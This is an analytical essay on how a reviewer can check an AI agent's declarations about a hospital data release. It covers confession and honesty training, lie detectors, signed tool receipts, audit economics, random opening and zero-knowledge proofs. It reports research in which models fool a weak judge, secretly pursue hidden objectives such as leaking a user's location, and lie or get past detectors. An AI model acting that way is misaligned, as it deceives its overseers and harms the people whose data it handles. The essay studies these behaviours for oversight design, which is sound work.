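In one OpenAI experiment, a weaker, easily fooled model scored both the answers and the confessions of the model being trained. That model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so the judge's scores for them rose while a stronger evaluator's fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had not complied.

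OpenAI's explanation is that a model can generally produce a truthful account backed by evidence more easily than a coherent invention that gets past the judge. OpenAI calls this a key assumption. It seems plausible for a word count, which anyone can check against the letter. It is weaker for a declared purpose, because a single word like "research" has no details that could contradict each other.

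It is also unclear how far the results show honesty. OpenAI chose tests that provoke bad answers, but such tests don't necessarily give the model a reason to hide those answers afterwards. A model without such a reason may confess readily even without special training. In that case, the training may have made the reports more thorough, which is useful, but we still wouldn't know how the model behaves when it has something to conceal. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

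Even if the method works, it does so only when nothing else depends on the confession. A declaration doesn't meet this condition, because the hospital's mail gateway may hold back any output whose declaration admits a fault. If someone later trained the agent on the outputs that got through, the training would favour declarations that admit no faults, and honesty would no longer be rewarded separately.

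### Models with something to hide

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave a model a reason to conceal. They first trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and each answer was followed by a question about whether it was true. The model learned to give false answers half the time and to admit this when asked.

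Next they gave the model tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task the model had to organise a day trip to a national park and also share the user's location indefinitely with an outside e-mail address. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an undeclared recipient.

When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means that an interrogator finds every hidden objective and raises no false alarms. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

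The trained model still pursued its secret objectives about as often as before. It also reported what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded. In the day-trip task, an admission would therefore show that someone had told the agent to share the location, but not that anything reached the address.

Li and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training teaches a model to report the facts or its own beliefs. They picked difficult questions that the model got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. When they trained one version to call its answers true or false according to the facts, most of the gain in honesty on the secret objectives disappeared. When they trained another to call the wrong answer true, as the model seemed to believe, much of the gain came back. So this kind of training seems to teach a model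 to report what it believes. If the agent believes that the sepsis table has k = 10, honesty training will make it report k = 10, whatever the table contains.

The training also had to include real dishonesty for the model to correct. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit false answers that someone else had written for it, without learning to produce them, it no longer revealed any details of its secrets. As a side effect that would concern an operator, the trained model followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's in 61% of cases, down from 72%. The secrets were also given in the prompt, whereas a model that acquired a hidden objective in training might not be able to state it.

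Wang and colleagues compared many such techniques in five settings, three of which used models specially trained to lie or to conceal what they knew. Initially, the models responded honestly to an average of 27% of the queries. Training on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception raised the average to 52%, and adding instructions to be honest raised it to 65%, so the best techniques available still left many lies in place. These averages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers had selected or built the settings to produce lies, including one where the starting rate was 0% by design.

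Wang and colleagues also tested a method loosely similar to OpenAI's confessions. They trained models to give only honest responses in a special mode, while their ordinary answers could remain dishonest. This did not clearly work better than general honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in the special mode, so dishonesty can evidently carry over into answers labelled as honest. OpenAI's method differs in many ways, including its separate reward, so the two results don't contradict each other.

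### Detecting lies from outside

If a model still lies after honesty training, the operator could try to detect the lies. The simplest method is to show the model its own statement and ask whether it is true. Wang and colleagues found this surprisingly hard to beat. Given one lie and one honest statement, it picked out the lie about 82% of the time, compared with 88% for their best alternative. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that the same question also works well on censored models, whose falsehoods were not created for an experiment. In that study, general honesty training improved detection in one of two models but not in the other.

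More elaborate detectors have had disappointing results. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had told without being instructed to. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat a suitably prompted model that had not been trained for the task, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors.

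Even successful tests of lie detectors are hard to interpret. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), show that many of the models researchers had trained to lie for such tests don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector that misses such a "lie" may have made no error. They built 13 replacements that reason explicitly about their hidden behaviour and then deny it when asked. They did not train any of these models to evade the detectors, which would have made the test much harder.

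For the hospital, a lie detector would probably also miss most wrong values of k, because they would come from guesses and mistakes rather than from statements that the model believes to be false.

### Comparing claims with receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that relies less on the model's honesty. An agent uses a tool by sending a request to the software around it, which runs the tool. In Basu's system, this software also writes a receipt for every call, recording the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts from the output. The software signs each receipt with a key that the model never receives.

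The model then writes its response and adds metadata that classifies each claim. A claim may come directly from a tool, be an inference, cite an outside source, state that nothing was found, or have no support. (Basu takes these categories from a classical school of Indian philosophy.) For most claims, the model must also name the receipt it relies on, and the software compares each of these claims with its receipt. If the model reports five e-mails from Alice but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the model invented the tool call.

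Claude supplied the metadata in about 92% of cases, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. At Claude's rate, about 800 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly outputs would lack metadata. Basu treats every claim in a response without metadata as unsupported, which is a sensible default.

On 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system detected 91% of the errors Basu had inserted and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean cases. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, but only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts from a tool, because that check depends partly on the model classifying its own claims honestly. Basu acknowledges that a model that consistently falsified its metadata could get past this check, though not the checks for invented calls and wrong counts. The results come from a single author and were measured on inserted errors; real errors may be subtler.

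The method works fairly well for the hospital's k, the size of the smallest group in the table. If a script counts that group and gets three, the receipt records three, and a declaration of "k = 10" fails the comparison without anyone opening the table. If no script ran, there is no receipt, and the software can mark the number as a guess. The method doesn't catch errors in the script itself, because Basu checks claims only against the tool's output.

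The receipts protect the hospital from its model, but they give a reviewer less protection from the hospital. Unlike the digital signature on a declaration, a receipt's signature is made and checked with the same secret key, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. Basu also describes the number of results as tamper-proof, but in the format he prints, the signature covers the hash of the output and not the number. A reviewer without the output could not recount the results, and so could not tell whether someone had changed a three to a ten.

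### Recipient, anonymisation and purpose

A perfectly honest agent could still declare all three items wrongly, because it usually lacks some of the facts.

| Item | What the agent usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | the address it gave to the mail software | who opens the message, and who gets the table next |
| Anonymisation | the table, and a count if it ran one | earlier releases, and what the recipient already holds |
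| Purpose | the purpose in its instructions | evidence of what University X will do |

The agent's claim about the recipient can at least be compared directly with the tool's record, since both can give the address. If the agent sent the table to a departmental mailbox but declared the professor as the recipient, a receipt would show the mismatch. It would not record any later forwarding.

The agent can have the value of k computed, but k describes only one table. If the hospital sent University X a similar table in March, someone might compare the two and single out a patient who appears only in the new one. An agent with no memory of previous jobs cannot take this into account, and neither honesty training nor a receipt for the count would help. The agent could honestly declare "k = 10 for this table, earlier releases not checked", which is much more useful than "k = 10" alone.

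The agent relies on what others tell it more for purpose than for any other item. If its instructions describe the table as research data, an honest agent will declare "research", even if whoever wrote the instructions knew that a sponsor wanted the table for marketing. The information Li and colleagues recovered from their model was likewise the content of its instructions.

Models can be wrong even about their own identity. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026), a preprint about models that developers release under code names, reports that users tried some 300 times to get such models to identify themselves and got no credible answer. Locally run models from the same family as one of the code-named models said they were Claude. Xi therefore prefers evidence that the model doesn't write, such as archived specifications and the way its software splits text into units. For the declared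 purpose, the corresponding evidence would be the project file in the research office or the contract with University X, and the agent may never have seen either.

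## When does honest declaration pay for the operator?

Honest declaration pays when the expected penalty for a false one exceeds what the operator gains from it. Even an honest agent relies on what the hospital's staff tell it, so the truth of a label depends partly on what the hospital stands to gain or lose. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, in settings from arms treaties to train tickets, and their models give a rough idea of how many outputs somebody has to audit. Random opening allows such audits when the reviewer may not read the outputs, but it requires somebody else to read a small sample.

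### The deterrence condition

Suppose University X pays €5,000 more for a detailed sepsis table than for a coarse one, but its ethics committee accepts only tables with k = 10. The detailed table has k = 3. If the hospital labels it "k = 10" anyway, it gains G = €5,000. Let p be the probability that someone audits this output, d the probability that an audit exposes the false declaration, and F the penalty. Honesty pays if

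$$p \times d \times F > G$$

If F is €200,000, p × d must exceed 2.5%. The number of audits this requires depends on d, whose values here are assumptions.

| What the auditor has to establish | d | Lowest p that deters | Audits among 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the smallest group in the table | 0.8 | 3.1% | 313 |
| What University X does with the table | 0.1 | 25% | 2,500 |

An auditor who holds the table can count the groups but may overlook a column such as the admission date, so d is 0.8 rather than 1. For purpose, d is much lower because the auditor can't verify it from the table alone. Items that are hard to verify therefore need more audits or larger penalties. Deterring false purposes with only 313 audits would require a penalty of €1.6 million. If d fell below 2.5%, a penalty of €200,000 would not deter the hospital even if someone audited every output.

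The condition also assumes a separate penalty for each false declaration. A hundred false declarations would bring the hospital €500,000, so a single fine of €200,000 for all of them would leave it with a profit even if it were certain to be caught.

### Why not rare audits and enormous fines?

The condition is a simple case of a model by Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the other things they could do with their time and resources. The expected utility of the offence is

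$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where Y is the income from it, f the punishment and p the probability of conviction, which corresponds to p × d above. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, this reduces to Y − pf.

Such a person doesn't care whether p is high and f low or the reverse. The authorities do, because police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money between parties. Becker shows that under these assumptions the cheapest policy is to push p towards zero and raise f to compensate. He suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but severely punished those they convicted. For the hospital, 31 audits a month with a fine of €2 million would deter false values of k about as well as 313 audits with a fine of €200,000.

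Becker cites American data on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did. He infers that offenders like risk. The finding may not apply to a hospital's legal department, but it is a reason not to rely on fines alone.

The other objection is that some operators can't pay the fine. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Suppose the agent is run by a start-up with €40,000 instead of by the hospital. Deterring a false k would then require auditing about 16% of its outputs instead of 3%. Deterring a false purpose would require auditing 125%, which is impossible. A larger fine would not lower either percentage, because the start-up could not pay it.

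Insurance is of limited help. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so the injurer has little reason to buy it. An insured operator may also take less care unless the insurer can observe the operator's precautions.

A negligence rule works better in his model. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm, and taking care only makes harm less likely. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care pays nothing, so even people with fairly modest assets have a reason to take it. A similar rule for declarations would exempt operators who ran a prescribed test of k, including a check of every column, even if the declared k later turned out to be wrong. A start-up can understand such a rule and afford to follow it. But somebody has to write the test first, and a test for purpose would be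 much harder to write.

### Audits that the reviewer can't quietly drop

So far p has been fixed, but the reviewer chooses it and may change it in response to the operator. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

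Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If every passenger paid, inspectors would be a waste of money. If there were no inspectors, nobody in the model would pay. The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which

$$\text{share of passengers checked} = \frac{\text{fare}}{\text{fine}}, \qquad \text{share who dodge} = \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{fine}}$$

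The first formula is the deterrence condition again, where the gain from cheating is the fare and a check always detects it. The second shows that some cheating persists as long as each side only responds to the other. A reviewer who has found no false declarations for a year will be tempted to spend the audit budget on something else, and operators will then start to gain from lying.

The reviewer can avoid this by announcing the audits in advance and binding itself to carry them out. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspector checks whether a state complies with a treaty, using a test that sometimes raises false alarms. The state violates the treaty some of the time if the inspector decides each time whether to check, but complies if the inspector always checks and credibly announces beforehand how strict the test will be. For the hospital, this suggests that a published rule such as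 "313 outputs a month, whatever last month's result" deters better than the same number of audits at the reviewer's discretion.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also make honesty expensive. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest declaration with probability a, and the penalty is the same, the condition becomes

$$p \times (d - a) \times F > G$$

With d = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the reviewer would need to audit half of all outputs instead of a quarter. Vague definitions have much the same effect, because an honest hospital and an honest auditor can get different values of k from the same table if nobody has specified whether an admission date counts as an identifying attribute. If auditors reject honest declarations as often as false ones, no number of audits makes honesty the better choice for the operator.

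The reviewer also has to decide which declarations to audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract in which only the firm knows its income, and the other party has to pay for an audit to learn it. The best contract with a fixed audit rule resembles a bond. The firm pays a set amount and is audited only if it reports that it can't pay, which is the report that would save it money.

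By the same logic, the reviewer should concentrate on checking "k = 10", which gets the table through the gate, and put little effort into checking "k = 3", which keeps it in. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, since a moderate chance of an audit may be enough to make a lie unprofitable. His auditors always find the truth, though, so the result applies better to k than to purpose.

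Inspections also have to be unpredictable in practice. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas in the model the fines exactly cover the cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Random opening

An audit requires somebody to see the payload, which the reviewer is not allowed to do. In random opening, the reviewer therefore chooses the sample and an authorised third party, the opener, reads it. The opener could be a doctor from another hospital who is bound by medical secrecy.

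1. Before an output leaves, the hospital computes its commitment, the short fingerprint that exposes any later change. It signs the commitment together with the declaration and a serial number, and sends all three to the reviewer. It keeps the payload and the random number that went into the commitment.
2. At the end of the month the reviewer closes the list, which now has 10,000 entries.
3. The reviewer draws the sample using a number that nobody could have known earlier and neither side controls, such as the next national lottery result. A published program turns this number into a list of serial numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation.
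4. The hospital gives the opener the payloads and random numbers for the selected entries only.
5. The opener recomputes each commitment and compares it with the one the reviewer received. If they match, the opener tests the declaration, for example by counting the smallest group in the table.
6. The opener tells the reviewer which declarations passed and which failed, and passes on nothing else from the payloads. A missing payload counts as a failure, because otherwise the hospital could lose the awkward ones.

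The first three steps must happen in order. If the hospital knew the sample in advance, it could label those outputs correctly and lie about the rest. If it had not committed to the payloads before the draw, it could hand over a harmless table prepared afterwards.

Under this scheme, the opener reads some patient data, though the reviewer doesn't. The opener sees only a small part of the outputs, but one of those may be a table with thousands of patients, and the hospital needs a legal basis for showing it to an outsider. A program in a secure enclave might be able to replace the opener. The hospital also has to keep all payloads until after the draw, so it can't delete them immediately.

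To check that a sampled file is the one University X received, the opener would have to compare it with the mail gateway's copy or ask the university for a hash of what arrived. The draw cannot select outputs that the hospital never declared, because they are not on the list.

### How many openings?

If a share q of the declarations is false, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

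$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For q = 2%, this reaches 95% at n = 149. The exact number is slightly lower because the reviewer never draws the same output twice. The sample size hardly depends on the total, so opening 149 outputs would also be enough for a list of a million. If all 149 declarations are true, either fewer than 2% of the whole list are false or the reviewer was unlucky in a way that happens at most one time in twenty.

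A sample may include a false declaration that the opener fails to recognise. If the opener recognises a false k with probability d = 0.8, the reviewer needs 186 openings for a 95% chance of at least one discovery. For a false purpose, which the opener recognises with probability d = 0.1, the reviewer needs 1,497. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If only one of 10,000 declarations is false, the reviewer must open 9,500 to have a 95% chance of drawing it.

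A sample large enough to detect false declarations may still be too small to deter them. With 149 openings among 10,000 outputs, p is about 1.5%, and the expected penalty for a false k is roughly €2,400, less than half of what the hospital gains. The reviewer would probably notice if the hospital lied 200 times a month, but each lie would still benefit the hospital unless the penalty grew. One remedy is to agree beforehand that a single failure leads to a much larger sample the following month, at the hospital's expense.

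### An opener whom the hospital pays

The hospital would probably prefer to choose and pay the opener itself, as companies do with most auditors, but evidence from India suggests that this could ruin the scheme. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors already had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and risked losing the certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet an audit usually sold for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

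For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent another agency to repeat a random 20% of the measurements unannounced. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a plant met the standard, often with a reading just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to make such a report. Auditors who worked under both at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. The plants also cut their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

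Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that other industries may differ. But the hospital's case is similar enough for the reviewer to copy all of them, by assigning openers at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second opener repeat some of the work. Repeating the work would be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution changes from week to week, because a second opener can check the commitment to confirm that they have exactly the same table.

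### Errors the operator volunteers

A reviewer can also learn about false declarations from the operator itself. Suppose the hospital discovers in June that its script has ignored the admission date since March. It could tell the reviewer, or say nothing and hope that the audit draw misses those tables. If it faces €200,000 per table whether it reports the error or is caught, saying nothing is much cheaper.

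In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give two reasons to treat self-reporters differently from people who don't report. The authority saves the cost of detecting self-reporters, and self-reporters face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which removes a risk that most people would pay to avoid.

The discount has to be surprisingly large. If the reviewer audits 3.75% of outputs and d is 0.8, a hidden false declaration costs the hospital €6,000 on average. Halving the fine for volunteers to €100,000 would therefore achieve nothing. A charge of €5,500 would work:

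| What the hospital does | Gain | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares k = 3 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Declares k = 10 and says nothing | €5,000 | €6,000 | −€1,000 |
| Declares k = 10 and later volunteers the error | €5,000 | €5,500 | −€500 |

Honesty from the start is still the best choice, but a hospital that has already made a false declaration does better by reporting it. The charge for self-reporting has to be more than the gain from the false declaration and less than the expected penalty. If it were €1,000, the hospital could lie, report itself and keep €4,000 of the gain.

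In practice the range is narrower, because a hospital that reports an error may also have to recall the table and inform patients, and it will take that burden into account. The reviewer could instead make the hospital repay whatever it gained and add only a small charge. The total for an honest mistake that brought in nothing would then be close to zero, which would avoid discouraging hospitals from looking for their own mistakes.

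In random opening, the reviewer should accept corrections at the lower rate only until the draw. After that, the hospital knows which tables the opener will see, so it could report only the errors in those tables.

### Penalties in force

This assumes that someone is allowed to impose F. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) would treat the hospital as a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and its term "operator" includes deployers. The amounts in this table are upper limits. In each row the higher of the two figures normally applies, and the percentage is of worldwide annual turnover.

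| Provision | Conduct | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | giving a national authority or certification body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |
| AI Act, Article 101 | giving the European Commission such information in reply to a request, as a provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR, Article 83 | breaching the duty to keep an internal record | €10 million or 2% |
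| GDPR, Article 83 | breaching the duty to inform the people concerned, or processing their data without a legal basis | €20 million or 4% |

The AI Act figures are those adopted in 2024. The Omnibus of July 2026 has since amended parts of the Act. For small companies, Article 99 applies the lower of the two figures.

Neither provision of the AI Act clearly covers a false "k = 10" on a table sent to University X, because the university is not an authority and has not made an official request. The hospital would risk a fine under Article 99 if it repeated the claim in response to a national authority's request. Data-protection law applies more directly. If the rows identify patients and the hospital had no legal basis for disclosing their health data, it faces a fine for the disclosure rather than the false label, up to the highest limit in the table of fines.

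The GDPR also requires authorities to consider whether the organisation reported the infringement itself. Self-reporting can therefore count in the hospital's favour, but there is no fixed discount, so the hospital can't work out in advance whether reporting would pay. Each member state also decides whether its authorities may fine public bodies. A public hospital in a country that exempts them would risk less from a false label than a private hospital would, though it could still face orders and claims for damages.

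In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, which can include false statements about how a company handles data. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under this section. The Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main route to compensation in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A lower court had ordered payment of about $1.3 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on allows injunctions but not such payments.

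The penalty becomes serious once a company is under an FTC order. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had placed tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling users it would not do so by default. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first false declaration, F may therefore consist mainly of lost customers and private lawsuits. Most non-profit hospitals fall outside the FTC's authority.

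There has been little enforcement of these rules against AI companies so far. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 took effect only in August 2026, so a case is unlikely to have finished by early October. There appears to be no recorded fine for a false statement of purpose, anonymisation or recipient on an individual AI output. For now, an operator has to guess F, and one that expects no enforcement will set it close to zero.

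## Can a mathematical proof replace reading?

A mathematical proof can replace reading when a program can compute the declared property exactly from the payload, such as the size of the smallest group in the sepsis table. The hospital runs the check itself and sends the reviewer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the payload passed and reveals nothing else about it. Random opening requires an outsider to read a sample of the outputs, whereas proofs can cover every output without anyone outside the hospital reading any. Simple checks take seconds to prove. Free text is harder because the hospital has to prove that a particular language model classified it, and the model's classification may be wrong.

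### How to prove something without showing it

Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and holds them out again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

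*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists three properties such a proof must have. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), nobody can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). In practice, a false statement still has a tiny chance of passing, as with Anna's lucky guesses.

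The coin is essential because Anna could cheat if she knew the tosses in advance. Practical systems usually replace the coin with a hash of the proof so far, which the prover can't control. The prover can then send the whole proof as one file, and anyone can check it later.

The first step in proving that a program ran correctly is to compile it into equations. For example, b × (b − 1) = 0 holds only if b is 0 or 1. The prover then shows that it has secret values that satisfy all the equations. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the number of equations, which grows quickly because they have to cover every branch of the program and the longest possible run of every loop.

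### What the hospital would prove

Let C be the encrypted output that leaves the hospital, D the declaration, K the key and m the payload. P is the agreed check, a program that returns 1 if the payload matches the declaration. The hospital proves that it knows K and m such that

$$m = \mathrm{Dec}(K, C) \quad\text{and}\quad P(m, D) = 1$$

where Dec is decryption. The reviewer sees C, D and the text of P, but never K or m. For "k = 10", P groups the rows by their identifying attributes and returns 1 if the smallest group has at least ten.

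The proof shows that the check ran on the output itself, which a published script or a commitment does not. If the reviewer operates the gateway through which outputs leave, C is the same encrypted file that goes to University X.

### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

A middlebox is a device on a network that inspects passing traffic and blocks what the network's rules forbid. Encryption normally prevents this inspection. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) describes a middlebox that can enforce rules on traffic it can't read. The main example is a network, such as a school's, that has to block adult websites. Before a browser visits a site, it asks a directory server, called a DNS resolver, for the site's address. If the browser encrypts the query, the school can't see which site a pupil wants.

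In the new scheme, each computer receives the list of blocked sites when it joins the network. It connects to the resolver as usual, but sends every encrypted query together with a proof that the site isn't on the list. The middlebox forwards the query if the proof is valid and drops it otherwise. The resolver needn't know about any of this. Each proof covers three steps:

1. Open the encrypted channel, by deriving the key and decrypting the query.
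2. Extract the relevant part, in this case the name of the site.
3. Check the policy, by showing that the name isn't on the list.

Opening the channel takes the most computation. The computer can't just supply a key, because TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most of this traffic, allows someone to construct a ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two different keys. A pupil could prove that the harmless message is allowed while the resolver, using the other key, reads the forbidden one. The proof therefore derives the key again from the handshake, the exchange in which the two computers agreed on it. The public part of that exchange passed through the middlebox, and only one key is consistent with it.

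Extraction can go wrong in a similar way. To test the first line of a web request, the program itself has to find the first line break. If the computer supplied the position instead, it could give the position of a later line that it had written to satisfy the rule.

For the policy check, Grubbs and colleagues used a list of two million sites. The program sorts the list alphabetically and hashes it into a tree. The computer then proves that the queried name falls between two neighbouring entries, without comparing it with every entry. If "apple" and "cherry" are neighbours, "banana" can't be on the list.

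They measured these times on an eight-core server:

| What the computer proves | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|
| The key is right, repeating the full handshake | 94.0 s |
| The key is right, using a shortcut | 16.5 s |
| A query is for a permitted site | 3.1 s or 6.8 s, depending on the DNS protocol |
| A query goes to an approved resolver, whose name the encryption hides | 6.4 s |
| A new connection carries ordinary web traffic | 21.0 s |

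The shortcut relies on a check value that the server already sends during the handshake. For DNS queries, the computer proves the key once per connection and afterwards only shows that it is still using the same one. Checking a proof took the middlebox less than five milliseconds. Grubbs and colleagues built and timed the proofs but did not build a complete middlebox.

Their proof system also depends on a setup file, and anyone who generates it dishonestly can forge proofs. The reviewer, not the hospital, should therefore generate the file. A dishonest reviewer couldn't use the file to learn anything about the patients.

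An earlier system, BlindBox, lets a middlebox search encrypted traffic for keywords. The sender sends each message twice, once with ordinary encryption and once with a weaker kind that permits searching. The receiving server has to confirm that both versions contain the same text, because otherwise a sender could attach a harmless searchable version to a forbidden message. In the hospital's case, the reviewer would depend on University X for this check, and the university may have wanted the false label.

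### How Zombie cut the delay

*Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) is a complete system built on the same principle. It adds about 0.4 seconds to a DNS query, compared with an estimated 1.2 seconds for the earlier design on the same hardware. The speedup came from a different proof system and more efficient equations. The new proof system needs no trusted setup, but its proofs are larger (30 kilobytes instead of 128 bytes) and take about 40 milliseconds to check.

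Preprocessing shortens the delay further. The cipher combines the message with a pad, a string of random-looking bytes:

$$C = \text{pad} \oplus m$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for a bit-by-bit combination that the receiver can undo with the same pad. The pad depends on the key and the packet number but not on the message, so the computer can generate it, and prove that it did so correctly, before the user types anything. Generating the pad accounts for nearly two-thirds of the equations, and doing this part in advance cuts the delay to about 250 milliseconds.

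In asynchronous mode, the middlebox forwards each query immediately and takes action, such as blocking the computer, if no valid proof arrives in time. This removes the delay but lets some forbidden queries through.

With batching, the middlebox checks many proofs together. Each batch takes 121 milliseconds of computing time plus 38 milliseconds per proof, so larger batches take less time per proof. With 64 proofs in a batch, the middlebox handled 380 queries a second, almost five times as many as without batching.

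Many networks carry far more packets than that, and Zhang and colleagues consider Zombie practical only where few packets need proofs. The hospital meets this condition, since it sends one output about every four minutes. It could wait several minutes for each proof without much inconvenience, so it has no reason to use the asynchronous mode. A school can tolerate one forbidden query if it blocks the pupil soon afterwards, but a single table with k = 3 may expose patients as soon as University X opens it.

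### Proving that no cell is below ten

Suppose the hospital sends only a summary of the sepsis table. It has 400 cells, each giving the number of patients with a certain age band, sex and postcode, and it omits combinations without patients. The hospital wants to prove that no cell is below 10. For each count a, it supplies 16 secret digits that satisfy

$$a - 10 = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 32768\,b_{15}, \qquad b_i(b_i - 1) = 0$$

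The equation on the right restricts every digit to 0 or 1, so the sum can be any whole number from 0 to 65,535 but can't be negative. A cell of 14 passes because 14 − 10 = 4. A cell of 3 fails because it would need a sum of −7, which no choice of digits gives. (Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so −7 becomes a number much too large for 16 digits.) The reviewer learns that all 400 counts passed, but not what the counts are.

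The comparison takes 17 equations per cell, or 6,800 for the summary. Zhang and colleagues needed about 348 equations for each byte they decrypted, so decrypting a summary with two bytes per cell would take about 278,000. In their tests on a 16-core server, proofs with 129,000 equations took 0.4 seconds and proofs with 1.2 million took 6.4 seconds, so a proof for the summary should take between 0.4 and 6.4 seconds.

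The full table has one row per patient, so the program has to do the counting. The hospital can sort the rows so that matching ones are next to each other. The program then goes down the table with a counter that rises by one if a row matches the one above and otherwise returns to 1. Before each return, and at the end of the table, the counter must have reached at least 10. To test for a match, let x be the difference between the two rows' identifying attributes, written as numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a pair of equations that make y equal to 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise:

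$$y\,x = 0, \qquad W x = 1 - y$$

If x is 5, the first equation forces y to be 0, and the hospital can satisfy the second by choosing W = 1/5. If x is 0, the second equation forces y to be 1. The program doesn't need to check that the hospital sorted the table, because a table with a group of three can never pass. A badly sorted table might fail even if its groups are large enough.

Size is a bigger problem here. A table with 5,000 patients and 100 bytes per row would need about 174 million equations for decryption alone, almost 150 times the largest set Zhang and colleagues tested, which already used 10 gigabytes of memory. The hospital would have to split the proof into pieces and carry the counter from one piece to the next in a commitment. Grubbs and colleagues suggest linking the steps of their proofs this way, but they had not built it. If proving time grows in proportion to the number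 of bytes, the decryption proof would take six to eight minutes.

A valid proof also proves only what P checks, and P may not check the admission dates. But P is public, so the reviewer, or anyone else who knows hospital data, can notice that omission without seeing the table.

The parties should also agree on P beforehand because a reviewer who could keep asking new questions could work out an exact count. Each proof reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question ("Is cell 7 at least 20?" "At least 15?"), and 16 answers are enough to find any count up to 65,535.

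### Free text

Some checks on text are exact too. Zhang and colleagues encoded five Microsoft rules for detecting American bank account, driving licence, taxpayer, social security and passport numbers. Such rules look for patterns and sometimes for a nearby clue, such as the words "driving license" within 100 characters of a matching number. Proving that a message complied, including decryption, took 0.2 seconds for 100 bytes and 6.4 seconds for 2,000. The hospital could similarly prove that a letter contains no patient number.

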